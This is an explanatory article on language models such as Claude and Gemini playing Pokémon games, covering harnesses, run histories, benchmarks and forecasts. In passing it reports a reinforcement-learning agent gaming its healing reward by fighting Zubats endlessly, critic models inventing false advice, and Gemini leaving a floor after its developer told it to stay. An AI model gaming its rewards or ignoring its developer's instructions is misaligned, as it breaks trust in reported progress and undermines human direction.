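# Frontier Language Models Playing Pokémon, 2025 to 2026

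## What does a language model do when it plays Pokémon?

Since February 2025, developers have had large language models play Pokémon games on public livestreams. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. The models on these streams (Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's o3 and GPT models) can also take in pictures. Companies sell them mainly for writing, coding and office work. To play, the model gets a screenshot of the game, writes some reasoning and picks a few buttons to press. It repeats this many thousands of times over days or months.

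Most tests of language models consist of separate questions. In a Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried in January 2026, Graham Neubig, who teaches language technology at Carnegie Mellon University, said that Pokémon shows a model's decisions and its progress toward a goal over a long period. He said this is closer to the work that people now want AI to do.

### The game as a task

The first runs used Pokémon Red or Pokémon Blue, two versions of a Nintendo Game Boy game developed by the Japanese studio Game Freak and released in Japan in 1996. The versions have the same maps and story and differ mainly in which Pokémon appear.

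The player walks a character across a grid of tiles, through towns, fields, caves and buildings. Wild Pokémon appear in grass and caves, and the player can catch them and carry a party of up to six. Fights are turn-based. Each Pokémon knows at most four moves, each usable a limited number of times, and every move and every Pokémon has a type. *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) compares the types to rock-paper-scissors. A water move, for instance, does double damage to a fire Pokémon. Winning earns experience, which makes a Pokémon stronger. A Pokémon with no hit points left faints. If the whole party faints, the player loses some money and reappears at the last Pokémon Center visited, where the party is healed for free. The player also loses time but can keep playing.

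To finish the game, the player must beat eight gym leaders, each of whom gives a badge, then the Elite Four (four trainers in a row) and finally the Champion. The player also needs several Hidden Machines, or HMs, items that teach a Pokémon a move for getting past obstacles: Cut for small trees, Surf for water, and Strength for boulders. *The Environment*, a page by developers who trained their own program to play Red, puts an average player's first playthrough at 25 hours. Game Rant gives 26 hours for the main story, citing HowLongToBeat, a site that collects players' times.

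Badges are the usual coarse measure of progress, but much of the difficulty lies between them. These are the main gates, in the usual order:

1. Viridian Forest: find the way through a maze of trees with a weak, newly caught party.
2. Mt. Moon: cross a cave whose floors connect by ladders, some of which lead to dead ends.
3. The tree on the road east out of Cerulean City: fetch Cut from a ship's captain in another city, teach it to a Pokémon, come back and use it.
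4. Rock Tunnel: cross a cave that is dark unless a Pokémon knows the move Flash.
5. Rocket Hideout: find a hidden switch, cross floors of tiles that send the player spinning, get the key to the lift and beat the gang's boss, Giovanni.
6. Silph Co.: search an office tower full of teleport pads, then beat a rival and Giovanni again.
7. Safari Zone: pay to enter, and find both Surf and a set of gold teeth before the permitted number of steps runs out. The teeth's owner gives Strength in return.
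8. Pokémon Mansion on Cinnabar Island: reach the island with Surf, work switches that open some doors and shut others, and find the key to the seventh gym.
9. Victory Road: with all eight badges, push boulders onto switches using Strength.
10. Elite Four: win four fights and then the Champion's without a Pokémon Center in between. A loss means starting again from the first.

After Mt. Moon, the chart in *The Environment* has several branches that a player can take in more than one order. But the tasks involving Team Rocket, the story's criminal gang, come in a fixed order, according to *Team Rocket*, a page from the same developers.

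The gates require the player to connect things that are far apart, but not to react quickly. To get past the Cerulean tree, for example, the player has to help a man called Bill north of the city, who gives out a ticket for the ship, then travel south, board, beat the rival and talk to the captain. The player also needs the badge from Cerulean's gym before Cut works outside battle, and has to go through the menus twice, once to teach the move and again to use it while facing the tree. Pleines and colleagues point out that nothing earlier in the game has required any of this. A longer chain starts in the Rocket Hideout, where Giovanni leaves behind a device that reveals ghosts. The device lets the player climb a haunted tower, where an old man at the top hands over a flute. The flute wakes the Pokémon asleep across the road to the Safari Zone.

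### One step of a run

A language model needs a harness (some sources say "scaffold") to play Pokémon. This software shows the model the game, carries out its button presses and stores its notes. The game runs in an emulator, a program that imitates a Game Boy on an ordinary computer.

The harness first takes a screenshot. In many setups it adds game-state text, which lists facts such as coordinates, party and money read from the emulator's memory. The model receives this along with its instructions, its notes and the recent history of play. It writes out its reasoning and ends with a tool call, a short formatted request that the harness can execute, such as a list of buttons to press. The harness carries out the request and takes a new screenshot. This cycle is one step, and a step may include several button presses.

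In an invented example, the player stands in a cave. The game-state text gives the position as tile (10, 14) and the lead Pokémon's health as 31 out of 52. The model's notes include the line "ladder at (10, 11), not tried yet". The model reasons that the ladder is three tiles up and the way looks clear, so it calls the button tool with up, up, up. The new screenshot shows a fight with a wild Zubat, which appeared after the second press. The third press did nothing, so the player is at (10, 12), one tile short of the ladder. All of this was one step, with three button presses. In the next step, the model has to deal with the Zubat.

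The example also shows that the model sees nothing between one screenshot and the next, a handicap that is easy to forget when watching a stream. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, written about a month into the Claude stream, explains that Claude could not see the character walking, or notice right away that an input had sent him into a tree.

A run is a full attempt at the game from a fresh start, by one model or by a stated sequence of models. No run fits into the model's context window, the limited amount of text and images that it can take into account at once. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to resend the recent history each time, and that history keeps growing. When it gets too long, the harness performs compaction, usually by asking the model for a summary, deleting the old history and starting a new one with the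 summary. Notes are text the model writes for itself that survives compaction; some harnesses call them a knowledge base or memory files. After compaction, the summary and the notes are the model's only record of its earlier play. If the invented cave above had a second ladder that neither of them mentions, the model has to find it again.

Sources differ on what to call a step and how to count one. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) counts one "action" each time the model outputs button presses, however many there are, which matches a step as defined here. Pleines and colleagues count each button press as a step. Skilled human players needed about 11,200 of these single-press steps on average to reach Cerulean City, so that figure cannot be compared directly with a language model's step count.

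### What the harness does for the model

In the barest setup, called vision-only, screenshots are the model's only information about the current game apart from its own notes. Game-state text spares the model from reading its position and its party's health off the screen. Some harnesses also mark the tiles the player can walk on, or keep a map of everything explored so far. With a pathfinding tool, the model only names a tile, and code finds the route and walks it. A critic model is a second model instance that reviews the playing model's notes or actions and suggests corrections. In *PokéAI*, a design for Pokémon Red by Liu, Sui and colleagues (2025), one agent sets a task, a second carries it out, and a third acts as the critic, judging whether the task succeeded before the first sets another. The team had built only the battle part of the second agent when it published the paper.

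Each of these aids does part of the task for the model. With a stored map and a pathfinding tool, a model in Mt. Moon mostly has to choose which ladder to try. With only screenshots, it must first work out where the walls are, which language models have been poor at. Engadget reports that David Hershey, the Anthropic employee who built the Claude stream, gave Claude access to the game's memory because it kept misreading the pixel art.

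Images may add little when a model already receives a good enough text description of the game. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark that covers several video games, tested two models on Pokémon Red with text alone and with text plus images. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3 in both cases. GPT-4o scored 38.9 with text alone and 41.7 with images added, a smaller difference than the spread across its trials. A model that does well in such a setup has shown that it can play from a written description, which is a different skill from playing by sight.

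The most direct evidence on harnesses comes from Karten and colleagues, who ran a competition on the opening of Pokémon Emerald, a later game, up to the first gym leader. Without a harness, they report, leading models made effectively no progress: they wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in dialogue. Putting the same models into general-purpose coding tools such as Claude Code did not solve the problem, because the agents lost track of where they were in the game. With the organisers' own harness, which included pathfinding and separate helper agents for battles and puzzles, models completed the route. The near-zero figure should not be stretched too far. It belongs to one stretch of one game, with models available by early 2026, and in an environment where the game keeps running while the model thinks. (Most game benchmarks pause it.)

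The model matters too. In the same harness, Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between about six and a half and almost 21 hours. An average human needed 1 hour 22 minutes. More recent models still differ widely on the easiest part of Pokémon Blue. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) measured how many frames of game time models used to win the first badge. Claude Opus 5 was the fastest at 160,021 frames, or some 45 minutes of play at the Game Boy's rate of about 60 frames a second. GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 frames and Grok 4.6 took 477,140, while Kimi K3 stalled during the opening errands. The human record is roughly 40,435 frames, or about 11 minutes.

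So when a model finishes Pokémon, the result depends on both the model and its harness. The Wall Street Journal article notes that GPT and Gemini had both beaten the original game by January 2026 and Claude had not, but that the harnesses may explain more of this difference than the models do. To let others see what a system was given, Karten and colleagues propose describing five things: how it represents the game's state, its tools, its memory, the feedback it gets, and whether anyone trained the model further for the task.

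### Crowds and trained agents

The format goes back to at least February 2014, when an anonymous Australian programmer connected an emulator running Pokémon Red to the chat room of a channel on Twitch, the livestreaming site, so that anyone could press a button in the game by typing its name. About 1.16 million people took part in Twitch Plays Pokémon, and they finished the game in a little over 16 days. The programmer chose Pokémon because it is turn-based and forgiving, and even terrible play tends to move it forward. The same qualities suit a language model, which may take many seconds to choose a button. When the crowd got stuck on the puzzle in the Rocket Hideout, the programmer added a mode in which viewers voted on each move, an early case of changing the harness in the middle of a run. The stream partly inspired Hershey, according to Engadget.

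A second line of work used reinforcement learning. *RL Quickstart* explains that an agent chooses an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the developers use these to improve the agent's choices. A 2023 video of such an agent playing Pokémon Red drew over 7.5 million views and led to more serious attempts.

Pleines and colleagues gave their agent 2 points for each event, such as winning a trainer battle, and 0.005 for each new tile it visited, plus rewards for healing and gaining levels. It started after the first errand, with a starter Pokémon that suited the first gym. About 85% of its attempts reached Cerulean City, in roughly twice as many button presses as humans needed. When it started with Bulbasaur, which can drain health from its opponent, it learned to collect the healing reward by fighting Zubats in Mt. Moon almost endlessly, and never reached Cerulean.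 No version of the agent got past the tree in front of the third gym.

*The Environment* aimed at the whole game but scripted parts of it. Its software supplied unlimited money, threw away surplus items when the bag was full, taught the party Surf and Strength, and solved the boulder puzzles. The paper justifies some of these scripts by noting that a person knows what an HM does as soon as they read its name, but an agent cannot learn this directly from the game.

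A general language model has been trained on text that covers Pokémon, so it can guess what the move Cut is for. Engadget reports that Claude could name the gym leaders in order before it started, though Anthropic had not trained it to play. But the model has no practised skill at walking around a corner, and it doesn't gain any by playing, because its parameters stay fixed during a run. Anything it learns during the run has to fit into the context window or its notes.

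Training has so far produced the fastest agent over a fixed stretch of the game. The winning team in the Emerald competition had a language model break the route into subgoals and write a script for each, then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improve on them by reinforcement learning. Their agent beat the first gym leader in 40 minutes. The best entry that relied on a language model in a harness took 1 hour 29 minutes, and the organisers' top human speedrunner took 18 minutes.

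## How did Claude get from three badges to finishing Pokémon Red?

On the Twitch stream Claude Plays Pokémon, successive Claude models tried to finish Pokémon Red from February 2025 until one succeeded in May 2026. When Anthropic released a new model, Hershey usually started the game over, so the results come from separate runs, mostly one per model. He also kept changing the harness.

Anthropic published a chart for the early models. Later step counts come mainly from viewers who kept track of the stream.

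| Model | Released | Furthest point on the public stream | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Three badges | Third badge at about 61,000 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Three badges, Celadon City | Lavender Town, just before Celadon, by about 52,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Eight badges, Victory Road | About 230,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Eight badges, Victory Road | Reached Victory Road in about 30,000 |
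| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Finished the game in May 2026 | Perhaps 112,000 (doubtful) |

### Internal tests and the February 2025 chart

Hershey works on the Anthropic team that helps customers build agents, programs that carry out long tasks without supervision. He told Engadget he wanted to understand how Claude handles very long tasks. He took up Pokémon as a side project around June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had the company's coding agent write much of the software. He posted updates in an internal chat channel. At that stage, it was news if Claude left the first house and found Professor Oak, who gives the player a first Pokémon.

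Hershey told The Information in February 2025 that the older Claude 3.0 Sonnet could not get the game going, while 3.5 Sonnet showed "glimmers of hope". Some early models also gave up and asked for a reset, according to Summify's machine-written summary of a hackathon talk by Hershey, which is a weak source. Viewers, by contrast, describe later Claude models as absurdly persistent.

The first published results came with the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. A chart in Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) plots several Sonnet models' progress against the number of actions they took. Claude 3.0 Sonnet never leaves the house in Pallet Town. An upgraded 3.5 Sonnet stops at Viridian Forest, according to the headset maker VIVE's description of the chart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beats the third gym leader, Lt. Surge, after about 35,000 actions. One viewer estimated that 35,000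 actions take Claude around 140 hours, more than five times as long as a typical player needs for the whole game.

The chart has some weaknesses as a comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use extended thinking, which means writing out long reasoning before acting, and the earlier models could not. Anthropic doesn't state how many attempts each model had. The bottom of the scale is also a bit unfair, because the player has to stand on the doormat and press down to leave the first house, and at least one viewer remembered failing to work this out at eight or nine.

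Anthropic credited the improvement to 3.7 Sonnet's ability to try several strategies and question its earlier assumptions. However, Hershey told Engadget that the model would still make a wrong guess and act on it for hours, whereas earlier models would have done so forever.

### The first version of the harness

The harness on the early stream gave Claude three tools. Claude used the first to press buttons, one or several per call, and the second to edit its notes, which the harness kept in a knowledge base divided into sections. The third was a pathfinding tool called the navigator. It only accepted tiles on the current screen, so it could take Claude around a corner or a tree but not across a cave.

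Claude also received game-state text, which on this stream included the badges, the contents of the bag and each Pokémon's moves. An overlay marked the on-screen tiles the character could walk on. Hershey also published a simple starter version of the program, and *I replicated the vision-only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* points out that it too combines screenshots with game-state text.

After each compaction, a critic model, which viewers called Critique Claude, read the notes and pointed out contradictions and gaps.

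The critic sometimes helped. In one of the 3.7 Sonnet runs, Claude had spent 69 hours around Mt. Moon when the critic noticed that Claude was going in a loop. Claude then crossed the cave to Cerulean City. But the critic was also a language model, and it sometimes made things up. During the Opus 4 run, Claude needed a Pokémon that could learn Cut and was battling a wild Oddish, which can learn it. The critic claimed that Oddish could not learn the move and recommended a Farfetch'd, according to a viewer's comment on *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* (2025), a page on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events. Claude then caught a Spearow and traded it for a Farfetch'd.

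Hershey wrote that he had chosen not to build the best possible system for beating Pokémon. He wanted to see what Claude could do with fairly ordinary tools. He told Engadget that programming a route would have been easy, but it would only have tested whether Claude can follow instructions, which Anthropic already knew it could do.

### Three badges, twice

Anthropic announced the public stream on 25 February 2025, according to BitDegree, a cryptocurrency news site. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made several attempts at the game on the stream. In what Manifold users called the second run, it reached Pewter City, where the first gym is, between steps 5,000 and 5,500. It left Mt. Moon at step 21,496 and reached Vermilion City 9,000 or 10,000 steps later. It got Cut between steps 55,000 and 60,000 and beat Surge at around step 61,000. It probably got Flash at around step 100,000, though the person who compiled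 the list of milestones was unsure.

The same model needed nearly twice as many steps to get its third badge on the stream as in Anthropic's chart. The harness may have differed, and Anthropic's early results came from a pre-release version of the model. Luck probably matters a lot too, since a model that takes the wrong ladder in Mt. Moon can lose thousands of steps. A chart with one line per model doesn't show how much runs vary.

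Other attempts failed. By the end of the first run, Claude's notes were largely false statements about its progress, and it kept searching the southern wall of Cerulean City for an exit. Hershey said that some runs are cursed and let viewers vote on whether to reset. Engadget reports that a promising run ended because Claude never realised it had to talk to Bill. Viewers writing in March 2025 called that run the second and said it earned only two badges, which doesn't match the Manifold list. Either the two groups counted the runs differently or one of them made a mistake.

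Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and emphasized its memory in the announcement, claiming that it was far better than earlier models at keeping files of notes. As an example, the company gave a "Navigation Guide" that Opus 4 had written while playing Pokémon. The announcement didn't include a new chart or a badge count. Hershey then told a reporter that Opus 4 had won three badges, the same as 3.7 Sonnet.

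Opus 4 earned no more badges on the public stream than earlier runs, but it got further into the game. It was the first run to enter Rock Tunnel, at around step 38,000, and it spent over 50 hours inside. A log that Hershey released shows it in Lavender Town, on the far side, at message 52,279. It reached Celadon City, which has the fourth gym and the Rocket Hideout, while the stream was down for several days. Hershey had reset the game by 7 August, and Opus 4 had not earned a fourth badge.

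*Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, an essay written with a long-time viewer of the stream, argues that Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 got no further in the story than 3.7 Sonnet, though they reached the same sticking points faster. Going by the Manifold record, this slightly understates the progress of Opus 4, which crossed a cave that 3.7 Sonnet never entered. But no Claude model won a fourth badge for about nine months.

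It's not clear how much we can learn about Anthropic's claim from the Opus 4 run. The announcement was about a model that creates and maintains its own files, an ability that the stream hardly used. The harness gave Opus 4 a single notes file. Hershey had found that this worked much better than letting the model make as many files as it liked, as 3.7 Sonnet had done, which usually made it play worse.

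### Opus 4.5 and 4.6 reach Victory Road

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was the first Claude model to get past Celadon City. It recognised doors, gyms and Pokémon Centers as soon as they appeared, according to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, and it went through Viridian Forest and Mt. Moon without much trouble. If it had written down how to get somewhere, it could usually get there again. The Lift Key in the Rocket Hideout was the first item it got that no earlier Claude had. The fourth badge took longer. Opus 4.5 spent about 8,000 steps circling the gym in Celadon without noticing the small tree that blocks the way. It left to do the Rocket Hideout, came back more than 13,000 steps later, and found the tree almost at once.

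Claude Opus 4.5 was then about 29,000 steps into the game. It still had to get through Silph Co., which took just over 50,000 steps, and the Pokémon Mansion, which took 112,000. Viewers regularly said the run was over and asked Hershey to step in, but Claude kept going and each time eventually stumbled on what it needed. By early February 2026, at about step 230,000, it had all eight badges and was pushing boulders in Victory Road. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about two weeks after Opus 4.5 entered Victory Road, and Hershey reset the game.

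Opus 4.6 got to Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, compared with 230,000 for Opus 4.5. Viewers thought the newer model was clearly better, but one run per model isn't enough to tell how much of the difference was skill. Silph Co. and the Mansion account for about 70% of Opus 4.5's total. The whole delay in Silph Co. came from one key lying on the floor, which Opus 4.5 walked past for weeks and then picked up on a random visit. With a bit of luck there, its total would have been tens of thousands of steps lower.

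Opus 4.6 then got stuck in Victory Road for months. It solved the first boulder puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every reachable tile, but this took far too long in the later, larger puzzles. Viewers still disagree about whether it failed to see the switches or saw them and mistook them for decoration.

### The win in May 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, according to Value The Markets' *Anthropic Confirms Claude Opus 4.7 Release, Boosts Prediction Market Confidence*. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* describes the model's vision as substantially better because it takes in higher-resolution images. This fits what viewers saw in Victory Road, where Opus 4.7 could make out the switches and solved all the puzzles, although one took nearly a day. It narrowly lost to the Champion, bought healing items, and beat him on a later attempt. Viewers date the win to May 2026 but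 don't give the day.

They also thought that Opus 4.7 was only slightly better overall than the two models before it. Its most important improvement happened to be in the one ability that had been missing. It was also lucky not to have the move Dig. Earlier Claude models often used Dig to escape from a cave when they got stuck, which put all the boulders back where they started. When Opus 4.7 found the item that teaches Dig, none of the Pokémon in its full party could learn the move, and it later threw the item away to make room in the bag.

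The number of steps is much less certain. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a blog post that scores its author's predictions for the year, gives about 112,000 steps "over multiple months of play". The duration can't be right, because only about six and a half weeks passed between the model's release and the end of May. The step count is possible, since Opus 4.5 played its first 48,854 steps in a little over 300 hours, and at that pace 112,000 would take about four weeks. But viewers reported exactly the same number for Opus 4.5 in the Pokémon Mansion, and the author had delegated much of the checking to two AI models, one of which may have picked up the wrong number.

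Even a reliable total would be hard to compare with the earlier ones, because Hershey let Opus 4.7 press more buttons per step. One viewer suspected that Opus 4.7 pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to get equally far.

### How pure a test was it?

*Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* calls the stream "a purer test of LLM ability" than its rivals, because the harness was consistently simple and Hershey left the model alone. The claim has some merit. Claude had no stored map of the places it had explored and could not name a destination beyond the edge of the screen, while Gemini's harness offered both. More importantly, Hershey did not build a tool to rescue a model in the middle of a run. The creator of another Manifold market, *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?*, allowed general improvements to a harness during a run, but refused to count Gemini's first win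 because its developer had added a separate model instance for boulder puzzles partway through.

Between runs, however, the Claude harness changed quite often:

- For Opus 4, Hershey replaced the model's collection of notes files with a single file.
- For Opus 4.5, he taught the navigator to use Surf and to find the side entrances of gatehouses. Levine, who posted an excerpt from Hershey's own list of changes, also quotes two that concern the spin tiles in the Rocket Hideout. The navigator no longer walked onto these tiles by accident, and the harness waited until the character had stopped spinning before it took the next screenshot. Hershey also removed a number of prompts written for particular situations.
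- For Opus 4.7, he added a tool for zooming in on part of the screen and another for storing screenshots, or pieces of them, to look at later. The model could queue longer sequences of buttons, and could press A several times in one step to get through dialogue and menus.
- By the time of Opus 4.7, Hershey had also taken away the critic model, some hints about reading the graphics and much of the general advice in the prompt. He had loosened the limits on notes files too.

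So the harness got weaker in some ways and stronger in others. Some of the additions clearly helped at places where earlier models had failed, which matters when comparing the models. The Rocket Hideout had stopped Claude models for months, and Hershey made its spin tiles easier to handle just before Opus 4.5 got through. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* says that this made the hideout easier, though still far from trivial, and that one group of spin tiles took Opus 4.5 some 9,000 steps. The Celadon gym is better evidence that the model itself improved, because it had also stopped earlier Claude models and none of the listed harness changes had to do with seeing the tree there.

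Viewers report that Opus 4.7 could see the switches in Victory Road without the zoom tool, and mainly needed the tool to read the arrows in the Rocket Hideout. The change to button presses may have mattered more in Victory Road, according to one of them. Running from a wild Pokémon now took fewer steps, so these fights used up less of the context window while Claude was keeping track of where the boulders were.

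The only way to settle this would be to rerun the old models in the new harness, and nobody has done so. A full game takes too long and costs too much, and the developers of the main streams each get free use of only one company's models. Opus 4.6 had already reached the same cave in the old harness. With Opus 4.7's tools, it might have finished the game, or it might have gotten lost for other reasons.

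Some viewers also wondered whether Anthropic had started training its models on Pokémon once the stream became well known. There is no evidence that it did. The gradual improvement makes this less likely, as does the timing, since Anthropic would have had more reason to do it in 2025, when competitors were beating it at its own test. Overall, the stream is good evidence that Claude got better at the game between early 2025 and 2026, because later models got much further without obviously more help, but it doesn't reliably show how much each model improved on the one before.

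### What forecasters expected

In February 2025, Hershey doubted that 3.7 Sonnet would finish the game. He told The Information that even if it escaped from Mt. Moon, it would struggle to find an efficient enough route through the Safari Zone. 3.7 Sonnet never got that far. Opus 4.5 later got through the Safari Zone in only about 8,000 steps, and viewers who had dreaded the area were surprised by how smoothly it went.

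Outsiders were more optimistic. Metaculus' *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025), a forecasting question that opened on 11 March 2025, at one point had a median forecast of 13 July 2025, with only a 4.9% chance that the win would come after the end of the year. Just five people had made forecasts by then. When the number had grown to eight, the estimate had moved beyond 31 December. Claude won about ten months after the earlier median date. One person who had been posting updates for the other forecasters later took part of the blame, saying that his impressions from the stream had made them expect faster progress.

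Traders on Manifold made a similar mistake about Opus 4. In the market *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?*, they at one point put the chance of a fourth badge at 73%. They did expect slow progress, giving only a 21% chance that Claude would beat Celadon's gym leader or find the Lift Key by step 200,000. But under the rules, every open bet lost when Hershey reset the game, so traders also had to guess how long he would let the run continue. Any forecast of Claude's win also depends on how long a run is allowed to continue. Opus 4.5 might have finished eventually if it had been allowed to play on, as at least one viewer expected, but its run ended when the next model arrived.

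The early forecasts made sense given what people knew. Within a year, Claude had gone from failing to leave a house to winning three badges, and another improvement of that size would have taken it most of the way through the game, but the next few models didn't improve that much. Forecasters did much better in 2026, when Claude had already reached the last cave and had little of the game left. Since February, most forecasters on a new Metaculus question had expected a win in May or June, according to a viewer who followed it. In January, Planned Obsolescence gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year an AI would play Pokémon, or a game of similar difficulty, as well as a typical ten-year-old, using a harness no more helpful than Claude's. By August, Planned Obsolescence counted this as achieved, citing Opus 4.7's win and a later model's faster run through another Pokémon game.

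Another early Manifold market, *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?*, stood at 44% when only a handful of people had traded on it. It resolved to yes on 12 June 2025, eleven months before Claude finished the game.

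## How did Gemini finish Pokémon Blue first, and how much did its harness help?

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue on 2 May 2025, a year before Claude finished Red. It was the first frontier language model, meaning one of the most capable general models of its time, to finish a Pokémon game. (A small neural network had finished Red that February, but its developers had trained it on the game, with rewards tailored to particular maps.)

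Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no connection to Google who goes by Joel Z online, ran the attempt. He got the idea from Claude's stream and started his own on Twitch, Gemini Plays Pokémon, on 28 March 2025. He writes on its About page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), that Claude's harness had many shortcomings and that he wanted to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools.

### The two runs of 2025

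Zhang built the harness while Gemini played, changing it when the model ran into trouble. The first run took 813 hours, with Gemini playing almost around the clock for five weeks. Zhang then stopped changing the harness and started a new game, which Gemini finished in half the time.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 28 March 2025 | 22 May 2025 |
| Version of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Experimental 03-25 | Preview 05-06 |
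| Harness | Changed during the run | Fixed |
| Time | 813 hours | 406.5 hours |
| Steps | About 106,500 | 36,801 |
| Attempts at the Safari Zone | 17 | 5 |

The times come from *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report by Google's Gemini Team that describes both runs and thanks Zhang for sharing his design. The step totals come from a viewer. The report's "actions" are the same as steps here. The first total is probably too low, because the counter on the stream did not work for about the first 48 hours. As of April, Zhang had not corrected the count because he didn't know how many steps were missing.

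The second run needed about a third as many steps as the first, but it saved proportionally less time because each step took longer. By these figures, a step averaged about 40 seconds in the second run and about 27 in the first. The second run also covered more of the game. In the first run, Gemini took the easy sea route from Pallet Town to Cinnabar Island. In the second, it went through the Seafoam Islands, an optional cave with boulder puzzles on five floors, which the report describes as probably the hardest dungeon in the game.

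The harness was one of several changes that could explain the improvement in the second run. That run also used a newer version of the model, and its prompt now told Gemini to play as if it had never seen the game, to stop it from chasing false objectives it remembered from other Pokémon games. Luck also played a part. In the first run, Gemini failed one of its Safari Zone attempts because its bag was full and it could not accept an item it needed. One run in each condition is not enough to tell how much the finished harness contributed.

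### What each part of the harness made up for

The harness's most basic aid was text describing the state of the game. Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on this text because it struggled to read the Game Boy's pixels, though it did well on tests with ordinary photographs. The harness also sent a screenshot with a grid drawn over it. When Zhang removed all images during one part of the game, the model played about as well as before. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), a blog post about the report, treats this as a lesson in how much an agent's performance depends on the information its developers choose to give it. The test was informal, and Google gives no numbers for it, but it agrees with the *Orak* result for the same model. We can therefore infer very little from Gemini's win about whether it could have played from the screen.

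The text included a map of the ground that Gemini had explored. For each tile, the harness recorded how often the character had stood on it and its type, such as water, grass, a spin tile or a tree that Cut removes. It also labelled warps (doors, ladders and cave entrances that lead to another map). Tiles that Gemini had not seen stayed hidden. The labels compensated for the model's poor vision, and the stored map preserved layouts that the model could no longer remember once compaction had deleted the steps in which it walked there. Zhang argues that people build a map in their heads as they play, and that language models can't yet do this for themselves.

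The map's unexplored edges also gave Gemini places to go when it followed its instructions to explore. After the first win, Zhang left the stream running, and Gemini got lost in Mt. Moon, a cave it had already crossed on its way to the Champion. One viewer thought the complete map made navigation harder, because it had no unexplored areas left to draw the model in the right direction.

For long routes, Gemini could call a helper named the pathfinder. This was a second instance of Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to work through a search algorithm in its reasoning, without running code, and then check the path against the map. Zhang introduced it on 14 April, when Gemini could not get through the maze of spin tiles on the third basement floor of the Rocket Hideout. An item and the right staircase are a short distance south there, but the player can only reach them by going the long way around, and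 Gemini tended to head straight for the goal in places like this. The pathfinder could solve the whole floor in one go, as long as its context wasn't too long. Elsewhere it found routes of up to 50 actions, and in an extreme case 150, often while reasoning over more than 100,000 tokens (words or fragments of words).

The other helper, called the boulder puzzle strategist, was also an instance of Gemini. Its prompt explained how boulders move, and it had to simulate a series of pushes in its reasoning until it found one that worked. Zhang added it when Gemini was in Victory Road, near the end of the first run. Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles there without it but was making slow progress on the other two. Zhang says the model could sometimes solve these puzzles alone, but that the helper made it more reliable by concentrating on one problem.

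A critic model, Guidance Gemini, was meant to catch mistakes that the playing model kept repeating. Every 25 steps, it reviewed the last 100 actions, pointed out possible hallucinations and suggested what to do next. The stream labelled this advice "Walkthrough", which confused some viewers. Guidance Gemini generated the advice from its training data, and Zhang warns that it was often incorrect or incomplete. Sometimes the critic itself introduced a false objective.

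The harness summarized Gemini's history about every 100 steps and condensed those summaries every 1,000 steps. Gemini can take in more than a million tokens, but it played worse with a long history. Once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat earlier actions instead of making new plans. Google's team calls this observation anecdotal.

The harness could also hinder Gemini. On the Cycling Road, a slope constantly pushes the player south, and there are two tiles that a player can only escape by pressing buttons in quick succession. Zhang's harness left a delay between presses, so Gemini was stuck. It tried to get out for four hours before using Fly, a move that carries the player to a town they have already visited. Ordinary players don't have this problem, so the solution is unlikely to have been in Gemini's training data.

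All these aids still depended on a strong model. Google's *Gemini 2.5* report compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and faster model, in the same harness and with the same starter Pokémon. Flash did much worse. It couldn't plan routes as long as Pro's and often failed to find simpler ones. The helpers were also instances of Gemini, so a weaker model presumably made them weaker too. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote most of the two helpers' prompts, though Zhang decided which helpers to build.

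### Did Zhang help too much?

Many viewers objected that Zhang kept stepping in during the first run. His interventions were of quite different kinds:

- He told Gemini that it had to talk to a member of Team Rocket twice to get the Lift Key. Zhang describes this as a bug in the game, which a later version, Pokémon Yellow, fixed.
- He told it to stay on the floor with the spin-tile maze and solve it. Gemini refused and left the floor.
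- He edited the prompt to discourage it from planning routes across several floors at once, after he noticed that it was making them up.
- He limited its use of items for escaping from caves, according to The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue*.
- He refined the general advice in the prompt, which eventually covered such details as using Surf when a long route crosses water.
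- He added the pathfinder and the boulder helper.

In *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, Zhang argues that his changes to the harness were not cheating, because it was still in development and the changes were meant to improve the model's reasoning and decisions in general. He considered giving the model a walkthrough but decided against it to keep things fair. He says he never gave specific hints, apart from the Lift Key. He also points out that Claude's harness went through similar changes before its stream began, when nobody outside Anthropic could see them. He says that whether the map counts as cheating is subjective, but he doesn't think it does.

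His point about Claude is good, given how long Hershey had worked on his harness before the public saw it. The statement about hints is a bit too strong, because telling Gemini to stay on a particular floor is a specific instruction. But Gemini didn't follow it, so it can't have contributed to the win.

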